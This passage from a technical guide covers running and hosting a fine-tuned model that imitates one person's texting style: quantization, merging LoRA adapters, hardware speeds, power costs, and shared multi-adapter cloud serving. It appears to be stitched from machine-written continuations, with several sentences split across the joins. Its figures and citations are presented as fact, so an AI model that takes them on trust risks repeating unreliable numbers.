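./llama-quantize dana-f16.gguf dana-q4.gguf Q4_K_M
./llama-server -m dana-q4.gguf -c 4096
```

The first two commands follow the llama.cpp instructions that Debian Linux distributes. Q4_K_M is a popular 4-bit format. The last number reserves room for a 4,096-token conversation. A guide on the documentation site Mintlify recommends enough memory to hold the original and quantized models together, which is about 21 GB for an 8B model.

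Someone with a smaller computer can do all this on the rented machine. Ian's script merges, converts and quantizes the model there, then uploads it to Hugging Face. A home server without a graphics card then runs the model. When asked for an email arranging a drink with a friend, the tuned 3B model opened with "Hey, how are you?", while the untuned model wrote the subject line "Exciting Plans for Our Drink Date!" The tuned model also put a made-up date under Ian's name, because Ian's emails usually have a date there.

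Windows users may run into extra problems. *Suppressing Domain-Specific Hallucination in Construction LLMs* (2026) describes shrinking an 8B model from 15.3 to 4.7 GB. Unsloth's built-in export hung without an error message because it tried to install llama.cpp with a Linux tool. The developers fixed this by downloading the ready-made Windows version of llama.cpp. Ollama could not import the file from a OneDrive folder until they copied it to a top-level folder on the drive.

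That project set the temperature to 0.3, which suits technical answers but not imitation. Temperature, T, controls how the program picks each token. The program raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. If the model has learned that Dana writes "soz" three times as often as "sorry", a temperature of 1 keeps that ratio. At 0.3, the model writes "soz" 39 times as often, an exaggeration her friends would notice. A temperature near 1 is a better starting point, and the owner can lower it a little if the replies become incoherent.

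### Connecting it to a messaging app

The llama.cpp server accepts requests in the same format as OpenAI's service, so most chatbot software can use it once the owner changes the server address in the settings. Telegram is the easiest app to connect because it officially supports bots. A small program on the home machine checks Telegram for new messages, so the owner doesn't have to open the home network to incoming connections. For each message, the program sends the model a prompt in the training format and splits the reply into separate messages. WeClone includes this kind of connection.

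Anyone who finds the bot's name can write to it, so the program should ignore every account not on the owner's list. Bot chats also lack end-to-end encryption, so Telegram can technically read them even though the model runs at home. A more cautious set-up shows each draft to Dana and sends nothing until she approves it.

### Merging without losing the training

A merge can erase part of what the adapter learned. The worst cases involve models that their makers release in 4 bits. In *Scale-QLoRA*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an adapter for a 4-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B to sort bank customers' questions by topic. With the adapter loaded separately, the model got 93.0% right. After they expanded the weights, added the adapter and compressed the result to 4 bits again, it got 55.6% right.

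The reason is rounding. Suppose the permitted values are 0.010 apart and the adapter raises every weight by 0.001. In a model that comes in 4 bits, each weight is already at a permitted value, so it rounds back to where it was. In a 16-bit model, the weights can lie almost anywhere between those values. When the software compresses the merged model, the extra 0.001 pushes about a tenth of the weights over a rounding boundary, and each of those moves by a full 0.010, so the average change is still 0.001.

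The owner should therefore merge the adapter into the 16-bit weights and quantize only once, at the end. This also applies to QLoRA adapters, even though the model was in 4 bits during training. Debian's *llama-quantize* manual likewise warns that quantizing an already quantized model can severely reduce its quality.

Rounding can erase most of a very small update, even with 16-bit weights. *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* (Sandha, Bansal and Sundararajan, 2026) describes a deliberately tiny correction trained for a 120B model. Merging it at 16 bits lost about two thirds of its size, and merging it into a release that mixed 8-bit and 4-bit weights lost 93%. The share that survived rose as the correction grew, from 7% after 5 training steps to 38% after 158. Training on 13,000 single-reply examples for three epochs takes nearly 4,900 steps, so a personal adapter probably changes the weights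 more and loses less. The paper used the BF16 format. FP16, another 16-bit format, spaces values one eighth as far apart for most weights. Merging in 32 bits avoids nearly all the rounding but needs 32 GB free for an 8B model.

The owner can also leave the adapter separate. llama.cpp includes a script that converts the adapter to GGUF, and llama.cpp can then load it on top of a quantized model. *Replacing thinking with tool usage enables reasoning in small language models* (2025) kept the adapter for its 4-bit 8B model separate for this reason. However, a separate adapter slows the model down. In one test on a server, Li, Wang and colleagues found that each token took 24% longer to generate.

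The final tests should use the finished file, whichever method the owner chooses. *Pramana* (2026), which trained models to reason in the style of a classical school of Indian logic, repeated its whole evaluation after merging.

### What fewer bits cost in quality

As in QLoRA, each small block of weights has its own scale, and some llama.cpp formats add an offset. A weight w becomes a whole number q, and llama.cpp recovers it as

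w ≈ s × q + m,

where s is the block's scale and m its offset. Each bit removed halves the number of values q can take. This roughly doubles the distance between permitted weights and quadruples the average squared error. That is why quality barely changes between 16 and 5 bits and then falls quickly.

Kurt (2026), in *Which Quantization Should I Use?*, measured this on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The average score covers five tests of mathematics, common sense, instruction following, knowledge and truthfulness. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better.

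| Format | File size | Average score | Maths score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 16.1 GB | 69.5 | 77.6 | 7.32 |
| 8-bit (Q8_0) | 8.5 GB | 69.4 | 77.5 | 7.33 |
| 5-bit (Q5_K_M) | 5.7 GB | 69.4 | 78.5 | 7.40 |
| 4-bit (Q4_K_M) | 4.9 GB | 69.2 | 77.4 | 7.56 |
| 3-bit, medium (Q3_K_M) | 4.0 GB | 68.1 | 73.2 | 7.96 |
| 3-bit, small (Q3_K_S) | 3.7 GB | 65.5 | 68.3 | 8.96 |

The 4-bit version, Q4_K_M, is the sensible default. It uses about 4.9 bits per weight, including the scales and the parts kept at higher precision. The medium 3-bit version is only 0.9 GB smaller and scores four points lower in mathematics. Differences of a few tenths of a point are probably noise, since another 5-bit format scored slightly higher than the 16-bit original.

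Based on the perplexities, 4-bit storage probably undoes very little of the fine-tuning. Going from 16 to 4 bits raised the loss by 0.03 per token, and the smallest 3-bit version raised it by 0.20. Fine-tuning in Gandhi and colleagues' experiment lowered the loss on everyday dialogue by 1.84. The comparison is rough because Kurt used Wikipedia text and a different model.

### Whether quantizing harms a learned style

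Test scores could miss damage to a person's style. *ACE-Compression* (Ning, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared six models playing characters in 1,785 conversations before and after compression, using three kinds of 4-bit quantization and two kinds of pruning, which sets half of the weights to zero. Across all five methods, the compressed models kept an average of 87% of the original score for variety of expression, while the pruned models kept 74%. If each method counts equally, the averages imply that the 4-bit models kept about 96% of the score for variety, 97% for consistency over several turns and 98% for accurate knowledge of the character. Quantization therefore seems to make a character's expression slightly less varied.

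Personality questionnaires are less informative. *When Personality Meets Quantization* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave six models and their compressed versions a 60-question Myers-Briggs test, which sorts people into 16 types. The 4-bit versions matched the original's type in 9 of 12 cases and the 2-bit versions in 4 of 6, nearly the same rate, but most of the models shared a single type anyway. The test is too coarse to detect a change in someone's punctuation.

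Both studies tested models that were prompted to play a role or showed their default personality, not models fine-tuned on one person's messages. An owner can check for damage in a few minutes by comparing the loss on the held-out replies between the 16-bit and 4-bit files. If the loss rises by much more than the 0.03 in Kurt's results, a 5-bit file is worth the extra 0.8 GB.

llama.cpp can also take the person's writing into account when it quantizes. Its importance matrix tool runs sample text through the 16-bit model and records which weights matter most to the output, and the quantizer then stores those more accurately. *Small yet Assistive* used this method and also kept some of the attention matrices at 5 bits. For a personal model, the training conversations are the obvious sample text.

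### The speed limit for one user

To write one token, the program has to use every weight in a dense model. The weights don't fit in the processor's own small, fast memory, so it has to read them again from main memory for each token. That sets an upper limit:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token.

The Raspberry Pi 5, a computer the size of a bank card, has a memory bandwidth of up to about 17 GB/s (4 bytes × 4,267 million transfers a second). A 4B model at 4 bits takes up about 2.4 GB, and the Pi has to read all of it for each token, so it can write at most 17 ÷ 2.4 ≈ 7 tokens a second. An RTX 5090 has a bandwidth of 1,792 GB/s, so its limit with an 8B model of 4.9 GB is 1,792 ÷ 4.9 ≈ 366 tokens a second. The card could perform the calculations for about 13,000 tokens a second, so most of its computing power is idle when it writes for one person.

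| Machine | Bandwidth | Limit, 4B at 4 bits | Limit, 8B at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raspberry Pi 5 | 17 GB/s | 7 | 3.5 |
| Mini PC with two DDR5-5600 modules | 90 GB/s | 37 | 18 |
| Jetson Orin Nano Super | 102 GB/s | 43 | 21 |
| Mac mini M4 | 120 GB/s | 50 | 24 |
| RTX 5050 (8 GB) | 320 GB/s | 133 | 65 |
| RTX 3060 (12 GB) | 360 GB/s | 150 | 73 |
| RTX 4090 | 1,008 GB/s | 420 | 206 |
| RTX 5090 | 1,792 GB/s | 747 | 366 |

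Texting requires far less than 366 tokens a second. The replies in Shi and colleagues' datasets averaged about 20 tokens. At best, a Pi would write a reply of that length in three seconds with the 4B model and six with the 8B. The 2021 RTX 3060 would take about a quarter of a second.

Real speeds are lower than these limits, sometimes much lower. On a server with 96 processor cores, Kurt's 16-bit model wrote 2.8 tokens a second. The 4-bit version wrote 5.1, only 1.8 times as many, though its file was 3.3 times smaller. The 5-bit version was faster still, at 6.9, so speed depends on how efficient the code for each format is as well as on file size. The only reliable way to compare formats is to time two or three of them on one's own machine.

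A mixture-of-experts model reads only its active parameters for each token. In Qwen4-35B-A3B, these take up roughly 1.7 GB at 4 bits, so the upper limit on the mini PC is over 50 tokens a second, compared with about 5 for the dense Gemma 4 31B. A mixture-of-experts model is the best choice for a computer with plenty of slow memory, if the owner can manage the more difficult training.

A program can exceed the basic limit by using a small add-on model to guess the next few tokens, which the main model then checks in a single pass through its weights. According to InfoQ (2026), Google reports that this makes Gemma 4 E2B 1.6 times as fast and the larger E4B 2.2 times as fast. The gain may be smaller for a tuned model, because an add-on trained with the original Gemma will predict "sorry" where Dana's model writes "soz", and the program has to discard every wrong guess.

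### Long conversations and long prompts

The program also stores intermediate results for every token in the conversation, called keys and values, so that it doesn't have to compute them again. In each of its 32 layers, Llama 3.1 8B stores 1,024 numbers for the key and 1,024 for the value. At 2 bytes each, that comes to

2 × 1,024 × 2 × 32 = 131,072 bytes,

or 0.13 MB per token. Twenty text messages take about 42 MB, and 4,096 tokens take 0.54 GB. A prompt of 31,000 tokens, the length that Wellyanto and colleagues used, takes 4.1 GB, nearly as much as the model itself. It also slows down writing, because the program reads the stored keys and values for each new token. On the RTX 5090, the limit would fall from 366 to about 200 tokens a second. llama.cpp can store these numbers in 8 bits instead of 16, which halves the memory.

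The model has to read the prompt before it can write anything. The program processes many prompt tokens together each time it reads the weights, so this step depends mainly on computing power, which small boards lack. On a Pi 5, Google's LiteRT-LM program read 133 tokens a second with Gemma 4 E2B. At that speed, a 400-token prompt with recent messages would take three seconds, and five retrieved passages of 500 tokens each would take 19 seconds. A 31,000-token prompt would take nearly four minutes, and longer in practice because the speed falls as the prompt gets longer.

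Both LiteRT-LM and llama.cpp can keep the stored results between messages, so they process only new text. This works only if the beginning of the prompt stays the same. If the software puts retrieved passages at the top, every new search changes the beginning, and the model must process the whole conversation again. Putting the passages just before the latest message avoids this, but the training examples should then have the same layout.

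### Measured speeds

Google has published speeds for Gemma 4 E2B on several machines. The waiting times are for a prompt of about 1,000 tokens, and the last column also includes the time to write a 20-token reply.

| Machine | Reading (tokens/s) | Writing (tokens/s) | Wait for first token | Whole reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raspberry Pi 5 (16 GB) | 133 | 8 | 7.8 s | 10.3 s |
| Windows PC with Intel Lunar Lake | 3,751 | 48 | 0.3 s | 0.7 s |
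| Samsung S26 Ultra | 3,808 | 52 | 0.3 s | 0.7 s |
| iPhone 17 Pro | 2,878 | 56 | 0.3 s | 0.7 s |
| RTX 4090 | 11,234 | 143 | 0.1 s | 0.2 s |
| MacBook Pro M4 | 7,835 | 160 | 0.1 s | 0.2 s |

All the machines except the Pi used their graphics processors. The MacBook generated text faster than the RTX 4090, although the card has about eight times the memory bandwidth. With a model this small, software delays affect speed more than memory bandwidth does, so buying the card just to run it would be a waste of money. The card is faster with models of 8B parameters and above.

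The phones' results are good enough for a personal chatbot, and many people already have a suitable phone. *Small yet Assistive* copied its model to a phone over a USB cable and ran it with llama.cpp. A phone is less suitable as a server that answers messages all day, because it slows down as it heats up and its operating system may stop background programs.

On the Pi, speed and memory use depend heavily on which program runs the model. In Google's *Mastering Edge AI on Raspberry Pi with LiteRT and Gemma*, LiteRT-LM wrote 9 tokens a second and used at most 1,432 MB of memory. With the same model, llama.cpp wrote 4 tokens a second and used 4,406 MB, according to the electronics shop Circuitrocks. llama.cpp also read prompts at a quarter of the speed. But it supports many more models than LiteRT-LM, which has its own file format and so needs a different conversion of the tuned model.

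### Small boards and accelerators

*Cloud to Edge* (Renney, Trad and colleagues, 2026) tested several small boards with models of up to 3B parameters. The table combines its results for the 1.5B Qwen2.5 Instruct with Google's results, which are for the Pi 5 only. The Pi's peak power figure comes from *An Evaluation of LLMs Inference on Popular Single-board Computers* (2025).

| Board | Model | Writing (tokens/s) | Power | Price |
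|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raspberry Pi 5 | Gemma 4 E2B | 8–9 | Up to 10 W | $77.50 (2 GB) to $385 (16 GB) |
| Raspberry Pi 5 (8 GB) with AI HAT+ 2 | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 6.3 | About 6 W | $452 |
| Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano Super | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 9.1 | 12–13 W | $305 |
| M5Stack LLM module | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 2.6 | About 1.4 W | $100 |

The AI HAT+ 2 is an add-on board with an AI processor and 8 GB of its own memory. Renney and colleagues report that it makes the Pi 10 to 40 times as energy-efficient. But they measured only 0.3 tokens a second on the Pi without it, less than a twentieth of the speed Google got with a larger model, so something in their set-up was probably wrong. At Google's speed and 10 W, the Pi alone uses about 1.2 joules per token, compared with 0.9 with the accelerator. That saving isn't worth more than $200 to someone who only wants a chatbot. *LLM Inference at the Edge* (2026) measured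 a similar 6.9 tokens a second with the same accelerator chip and explains that memory bandwidth limits the speed, even though the chip is rated at 40 trillion operations per second.

Judging by specifications, the Jetson looks like better value than the Pi, with six times the memory bandwidth and 8 GB of memory for $305. But it generated only 6.3 tokens a second with Llama 3.2 3B, about an eighth of the speed its bandwidth allows. Better software might make it somewhat faster.

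### What the Raspberry Pi costs now

The Raspberry Pi used to be the obvious cheap choice. The 16 GB version of the Pi 5 launched at $120 and had reached $205 by March 2026. The company added $100 in April and another $80 on 2 November, bringing the price to $385 (Upton, 2026, *Price rises for some 16GB Raspberry Pi products*). The cause is the same memory shortage that has made graphics cards expensive. Raspberry Pi said in April that the kind of memory it uses had become seven times as expensive within a year. Upton, who runs the company, expects to reverse the increases when memory gets cheaper, but James (2026) warns in *Why the Raspberry Pi 5 now costs three times its launch price* that this may not happen soon.

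The 16 GB board is of little use for a personal chatbot. A 14B model at 4 bits would fit in its memory, but the bandwidth would limit it to about two tokens a second. The 2 GB version costs $77.50, according to *Price increases for 2GB Raspberry Pi 4 and Raspberry Pi 5* (Upton, 2026). It has room for a 1.5B model at 4 bits, which takes about 1 GB. Gemma 4 E2B should also barely fit with LiteRT-LM if the owner turns off the graphical desktop. A 4B model needs the 4 GB version, whose price rose by only $25 in April.

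A buyer may do better with another kind of computer than a $385 Raspberry Pi 5. Tom's Hardware's *16GB Raspberry Pi 5 hiked to $385* reports that hobbyists are moving to mini PCs for larger projects. A reader commenting on Raspberry Pi's April announcement said that a Mac mini M4 still cost €600. The Mac has seven times the Pi's memory bandwidth and could run an 8B model at up to 24 tokens a second. A desktop owner could add an RTX 5050 for $420 and get up to 65 tokens a second, although the card's 8 GB of memory leaves little room for long conversations.

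### A month's electricity

A Pi 5 running at its peak of 10 W for a month would use 7.3 kilowatt-hours (10 W × 730 hours), which costs $1.46 at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. The Pi draws less while it waits for messages, so the actual cost will usually be under a dollar.

A desktop with a graphics card uses most of its electricity while idle. If it draws 80 W when idle, leaving it on all month uses 58 kilowatt-hours and costs $11.68. Generating 600 replies at 600 W and five seconds each adds only half a kilowatt-hour, or 10 cents. Running the card at full power all month would cost about $88, but no single person chats that much. Switching the computer on for only three hours a day reduces the idle cost to $1.46, the same as the Pi at full power.

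The table spreads the price of new hardware over three years and is based on 20 replies a day, or 600 a month. It leaves out training costs. The Pi also needs a power supply and a memory card.

| Home set-up | Hardware per month | Electricity per month | Cost per reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop already owned, on three hours a day | $0 | $1.46 | 0.2 cents |
| New 2 GB Raspberry Pi 5 | $2.15 | $1.46 | 0.6 cents |
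| Desktop already owned, always on | $0 | $11.68 | 1.9 cents |
| New 16 GB Raspberry Pi 5 | $10.69 | $1.46 | 2.0 cents |
| New $5,000 RTX 5090 in an owned desktop, always on | $139 | $11.68 | 25 cents |

All but the last cost less than the 3.9 cents per reply that Wellyanto and colleagues paid for a commercial model with 25,000 tokens of old messages in each prompt. The comparison is too favorable to the cheap Pi, because a 1.5B model with a short prompt has far less information about Dana's life.

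### When a home machine makes sense

The best reason to run the model at home is that the owner already has a suitable computer. A laptop with 16 GB of memory can run an 8B model at 4 bits, and a graphics card with enough memory to train the model can also run it. Trying this costs nothing, and the owner can measure the speed before deciding whether to buy or rent anything.

Privacy is another good reason to run the model at home. With retrieval, each prompt contains old messages, so using a hosted model would mean sending parts of the archive to another company for every reply. At home, the archive and the model stay on one machine, but that machine still needs protection. A Raspberry Pi stores everything on a removable card, which its standard operating system doesn't encrypt, so anyone who takes the card can copy the model and the messages.

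Owning the hardware also makes more sense for heavy use. At 143 tokens a second and 600 W, a desktop with an RTX 4090 generates a million tokens in just under two hours, using about 23 cents of electricity. An owner who wants to test ten adapters on thousands of held-out messages can leave the tests running overnight.

Buying a powerful graphics card just to chat with a personal model makes little sense at current prices. A home machine is also a poor choice if other people depend on the chatbot, which will stop working whenever the broadband fails, the computer restarts for an update or someone unplugs it. These outages may be acceptable to friends but probably not to paying customers.

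## Hosting the model in the cloud, for one person or thousands

At the median price of $0.48 an hour, an RTX 4090 left on for a 730-hour month costs $350, the same as 135 training runs. If Dana's model answers 200 messages a day, each with a 600-token prompt and a 20-token reply, it processes 3.7 million tokens a month. The card could do that in about half an hour, so nearly all of the rent would pay for idle time.

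Companies that sell text by the token avoid most of this waste by sharing each processor among many customers. DeepInfra, for example, charges 2 cents per million prompt tokens and 4 cents per million reply tokens for its cheapest Llama 3 model. Dana's month of use would cost 8 cents at those rates. These prices are for the unmodified model, however, and it is harder to get a similar price for one's own adapter.

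The hobbyist taskylizard rented an A100 to run a model tuned on Discord messages and described that part of the project as "wasting my money". The model generated about 25 tokens a second. At the median price, an A100 costs $1,416 a month.

### Machines that start on request

Serverless hosts, such as the one Miller used, run a machine only when messages arrive. They charge more per hour, but only while the machine is on. Runpod's *Dedicated Serverless GPU API endpoints* lists an RTX 4090 at $1.10 an hour and the cheapest 24 GB cards at $0.69. Modal's *Pricing as magical as our product* lists Nvidia's L4, a slower card with 24 GB, at $0.74 an hour. Adding one processor core and 16 GB of ordinary memory brings that to about $0.92. Modal gives each customer $30 of free credit a month.

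The bill depends on how the replies are spread over the day. Suppose Dana's 200 daily replies fall into ten chats of ten minutes each. The machine takes 30 seconds to start and stays on for two minutes after the last message in case the chat continues. It would run for about 63 hours a month.

| Machine | Hours on | Cost per month |
|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 at the median price, always on | 730 | $350 |
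| RTX 4090, started on request | 63 | $70 |
| Cheapest 24 GB card, started on request | 63 | $44 |
| L4 on Modal, started on request | 63 | $58, or $28 after the free credit |

With only one such chat a day, the L4 would cost about $6 a month, which the free credit covers. If a serverless RTX 4090 is on for more than 10.5 hours a day, it costs more at $1.10 an hour than an ordinary one running all day at $0.48 an hour.

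The drawback is the delay at the start of each chat, while the machine starts the server program, loads the model and prepares the card. In *How we achieved truly serverless GPUs*, Frye, Belotti and Bubna (2026), who work for Modal, timed more than ten thousand starts with a model of about 1 GB. vLLM, a free program for serving models to many users, took 96 seconds on average. Restoring a saved copy of the running program's memory reduced that to 14 seconds. Even then, a larger model takes longer because its weights have to be copied to the card. Modal gives a typical speed of 1 to 2 GB a second, so the 16 GB of an 8B model would add 8 to 16 seconds, and an 8-bit version half as much.

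Runpod advertises starts of under 200 milliseconds. Loading a 16 GB model that quickly would require 80 GB a second, so the figure probably describes machines that already have the model ready. NVIDIA says a start can take several minutes on Kubernetes, software that many companies use to manage their servers.

A half-minute delay would be annoying in a search engine but matters less in a text conversation, where people often take longer than that to answer. The delay still costs money, because Runpod bills for the time a machine spends loading a model, and for an idle wait of five seconds by default. With such a short wait, the machine could stop and restart between almost all messages. If each start took 100 seconds, Dana's 200 replies would keep the RTX 4090 on for about 180 hours a month and cost nearly $200. A reasonable rule is to let the machine sit idle for at least as long as it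 takes to start.

A long default idle timeout can be just as expensive. Fireworks AI charges $8.00 an hour for an H100 and by default switches it off after an hour without requests. One ten-minute chat a day would cost $9.33, or $284 a month. People hosting a personal model on such a service can reduce this cost by setting a shorter timeout before they send the first message.

### Per-token services that accept adapters

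The cheapest option for one person is to use a company that keeps the base model running for all its customers and applies a customer's adapter when a request specifies it. Weights & Biases offers this and charges only for storage and use. The adapter must fit one of its supported base models, and the customer must store it in a particular US region. CoreWeave's *Inference without the infrastructure work* describes a similar service. Weights & Biases' *Serverless Inference* lists GLM 5.3 Flash, a much more capable model than Dana needs, at 15 cents per million prompt tokens and 50 cents per million reply tokens. Even at those prices, a month of her use would cost 60 cents plus storage.

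Cloudflare's *Using LoRA adapters*, updated in August 2026, says LoRA support is free while it remains in open beta. Each account can have up to 100 adapters, each with a rank of at most 32 and a file under 300 MB. A 42 MB rank-8 adapter fits easily, but the rank-64 adapter that bigghis trained would exceed both the rank and size limits. Cloudflare accepts adapters only for certain Mistral, Gemma and Llama models, so anyone planning to use it needs to choose a supported model before training.

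Other companies have moved away from this arrangement or describe it inconsistently. In 2024, Fireworks AI charged the base model's price to run tuned models and nothing to deploy them. Its *Cost structure* page now says that adapters require a dedicated deployment, meaning a processor reserved for one customer, but its pricing page still mentions serverless hosting for tuned models. Together AI's *Supported Fine-Tuning Models* refers to a list of models for serverless adapters, but the company's newer instructions describe only dedicated deployments. Sending a small test request is the safest way to find out what a provider supports and charges.

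### How one server holds many adapters

A per-token service can afford to host adapters because the fine-tuned models share nearly all of their weights. A company that rents its own processors can share weights between models in the same way.

When several people are waiting for replies, a server processes their requests together in a batch. It reads the base model's weights from memory once for each step and uses them to write one token for everybody in the batch. If each person had a merged model, the server would need a separate copy of the weights for each one and could not share the reading. It therefore keeps the adapters separate. For an input x from person i, each matrix in the model computes

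y = W₀x + (α/r)Bᵢ(Aᵢx).

W₀ is the same for everyone, so the server can multiply the whole batch by it at once. It then groups the inputs by person, multiplies each group by that person's A and then B, and adds the results to that person's outputs. Dana's and Tom's requests go through the same 8 billion weights, but only Dana's adapter affects her reply.

The server applies the adapter's two small matrices in turn instead of multiplying them together first, so a rank-8 adapter on a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix adds only 0.4% more multiplications per token. With 100 people in the batch, the server reads 16 GB of shared weights and 4.2 GB of adapters for each step, compared with 1,600 GB for 100 merged models.

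Two research systems introduced this in late 2023. Punica supplied the code that applies different adapters to different requests in the same batch. *S-LoRA* (2023) added a way to keep all the adapters in the computer's main memory and copy only the active ones to the graphics card. It served 2,000 adapters at once, while a version of vLLM that kept a full copy of the model for each adapter could fit fewer than five. S-LoRA also handled up to four times as many requests as that version. Its speed fell slightly as the number of adapters grew to around 100, then levelled off. *LoRA Land* (2024) was a public website that served 25 tuned versions of Mistral 7B to thousands of users from a single A100.

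Nobody maintains the original Punica and S-LoRA code any more, but their methods are now standard. *How Are Multi-Adapter LLM Serving Systems Evaluated?* (Kliukovkin, 2026) reviewed 62 research systems and the main serving programs. vLLM and its competitor SGLang use methods from Punica and can add and remove adapters while running. The operator sets how many adapters can be on the card at once, and the program moves out the least recently used ones. llama.cpp also lets each request choose an adapter, but it doesn't put requests with different adapters in the same batch, so it suits a family better than a business.

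### How fast a shared server is

In *LoRazor*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested recent software on one H100 with 128 adapters. Replies averaged 50 to 65 tokens, and the tasks included mathematics, medical questions and database queries. Dividing the tokens written per second by the reply length gives the following speeds in replies per second.

| Software | Llama 3.2 3B, replies per second | Mistral 7B, replies per second |
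|---|---|---|
| vLLM 0.30 | 52 | 25 |
| S-LoRA, adapted for the test | 40 | 34 |
| LoRazor | 134 | 76 |

vLLM slows down considerably when a batch uses many different adapters. In a batch of 256 requests to Mistral 7B, each step took 36 milliseconds with 8 adapters and 80 milliseconds with 128. For each adapter, vLLM reserves enough work units on the card to serve the whole batch, even if only two people are using that adapter, and the unused units still take time to start and stop. Reading the extra adapters explains little of the slowdown. Sizing the reservations to the actual requests, along with related tuning, made vLLM 2.4 times as fast on Mistral 7B without skipping any of the adapter calculations.

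LoRazor gets the rest of its speed by switching off the adapter partway through a reply and finishing it with the base model. This lowered accuracy by an average of 1.8 percentage points in the tests. It seems a poor choice for imitating someone, because the message could lose the person's style after the switch. None of the tests measured this.

LoRazor's results do not show that it is the fastest system. Kliukovkin found that reported gains over vLLM ranged from a few per cent to 57.9 times, but the 27 papers making this comparison set up vLLM in at least five different ways. The typical main experiment used only 20 adapters. An operator should therefore plan with the plain vLLM figure and test any faster system on their own traffic.

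### An example with 1,000 users

If a company gives 1,000 people a personal 8B model each, the adapters take up 42 GB in total. Modal charges 9 cents per GiB a month for storage and includes the first 1,024 GiB free, so storage costs at most $3.50 a month for all 1,000 people. Larger adapters would add little to the bill. Among 7,051 public adapters that Kliukovkin examined, the median rank was 16, and the median file for an 8B model was 160 MiB, four times the size assumed here.

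The number of graphics cards needed depends on the busiest moments. If 1,000 people each get 200 replies a day, the server has to write 2.3 replies a second on average. People text more in the evening than at 4 a.m., so this estimate uses a peak of five times the average, or 11.6 replies a second.

An H100 can handle that. At 40% of its peak speed, it processes a 600-token prompt in about 24 milliseconds. Generating 20 tokens takes another 12 milliseconds at the 1,650 tokens a second that vLLM reached with Mistral 7B. At 36 milliseconds per reply, the card can produce about 27 replies a second, close to the 25 in the test. Each reply spends perhaps two seconds on the server, so only about 25 people are waiting at any moment. Their adapters take up about 1 GB of the card's 80 GB, and the other adapters can stay in main memory.

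One H100 at the median price of $3.92 an hour costs $2,862 a month, or $2.86 per user if 1,000 people share it. If peak load is five times the average, it can serve slightly more than 2,000 users.

| Users | H100s | Rent per month | Cost per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | $2,862 | $286 |
| 100 | 1 | $2,862 | $28.62 |
| 1,000 | 1 | $2,862 | $2.86 |
| 2,000 | 1 | $2,862 | $1.43 |
| 3,000 | 2 | $5,723 | $1.91 |
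| 10,000 | 5 | $14,308 | $1.43 |

The cost per user stops falling at about 2,000 users, when the first card is full. After that, it jumps with each new card and then falls back towards $1.43. If each person gets only 20 replies a day, one card can serve about 20,000 people, and the lowest cost per user is 14 cents.

For a small group, an H100 is far more than necessary. A hundred users need 1.2 replies a second at the peak, which an RTX 4090 should manage with the base model stored in 8 bits. That would cost $3.50 per user.

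Giving each of the 1,000 users a merged model would cost $715 per user a month, because an H100 can hold only four 16 GB copies with some room for conversations, and the company would need 250 cards. Managed hosting can also be expensive. Fireworks AI allows up to 100 adapters on one deployment, so 1,000 users would need ten deployments. With one H100 each at $8.00 an hour, running them all month would cost $58 per user. Together AI merges an uploaded adapter into its base model, so each person would need a separate deployment, but adapters trained on its own service can share a deployment on some base models.

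The table leaves out several costs. Renting a second H100 in case the first one fails doubles the rent for 1,000 users. Training 1,000 adapters at $2.60 each adds $2,600, or 22 cents per user per month if the company retrains them once a year. Reserving the H100 in advance would lower the rent to $2,380 a month, based on Sarı's median of $3.26 an hour for reserved cards, but the company would have to keep paying even if its users left.

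### Peak hours

Peak load accounts for most of the $1.43. If an H100 generated 25 replies a second all day, the cost would fall to about 26 cents per user. With 2,000 users, it averages fewer than five replies a second, because the company has to rent enough capacity for the busiest minutes. According to Frye and colleagues, companies often use only 10 to 20% of the processor time they pay for when they run models.

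A larger service can reduce the waste by starting extra machines in the evening and stopping them at night. Modal's H100 price works out at $4.29 an hour, only 9% above the median for an ordinary rental. A service with 10,000 users needs five cards at the peak, but its average load would barely fill one. If two are on at a time on average, the cost falls from $1.43 to 63 cents per user. A service with 1,000 users can't save this way because it has only one card, which it can switch off only when nobody is texting. Having users in several time zones would also help, since their evenings don't coincide.

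The estimate depends on the size of the peak. If everybody texts at midnight on New Year's Eve, the peak could be 20 times the average, or 46 replies a second for 1,000 users. One card couldn't keep up, so replies would be delayed, but that is probably better than paying for a second card all year.

### Long prompts and retrieval

Retrieval raises the cost much more through longer prompts than through storage. The archive Guo and colleagues used contained 1.16 million tokens. Software has to turn each passage into a list of numbers before it can search an archive by meaning, and DeepInfra charges about 1 cent per million tokens for this. Preparing 1,000 archives of that size would cost about $12, and the text and its index would take less space than the adapters.

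But the model has to process every retrieved passage. Five passages of 500 tokens each lengthen the prompt from 600 to 3,100 tokens and cut the H100's speed from about 27 to 7 replies a second. A thousand users then need two cards at the peak, which costs $5.72 per user. With prompts of 31,000 tokens, the length that Wellyanto and colleagues used, one card would take nearly two seconds per reply, so the company would need more than 20 cards and spend over $60 per user.

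| Prompt length | Replies per second on one H100 | Cost per user with 1,000 users |
|---|---|---|
| 600 tokens | 27 | $2.86 |
| 3,100 tokens | 7 | $5.72 |
| 31,000 tokens | 0.5 | Over $60 |

The server can reduce this work by saving the intermediate results, called keys and values, for text that stays the same. But those computed with Dana's adapter are generally wrong for Tom's, so if 1,000 users have the same 500-word instructions in their prompts, the server has to process those instructions separately for each person. Kliukovkin lists nine recent systems that deal with this problem, but most either give slightly different results or need specially trained adapters. Keeping the instructions short is simpler, and fine-tuning makes that possible.

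### When a larger shared model is cheaper

The alternative is to train nothing and send samples of the person's writing to a large model that a provider already runs for everyone. Dana's prompt might contain 5,000 tokens of instructions and old messages (about 300 messages), followed by the 600 tokens of the current chat. Fireworks AI charges 30 cents per million prompt tokens for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and $1.20 per million reply tokens. Prompt text that it has recently processed and saved costs only 0.6 cents per million tokens.

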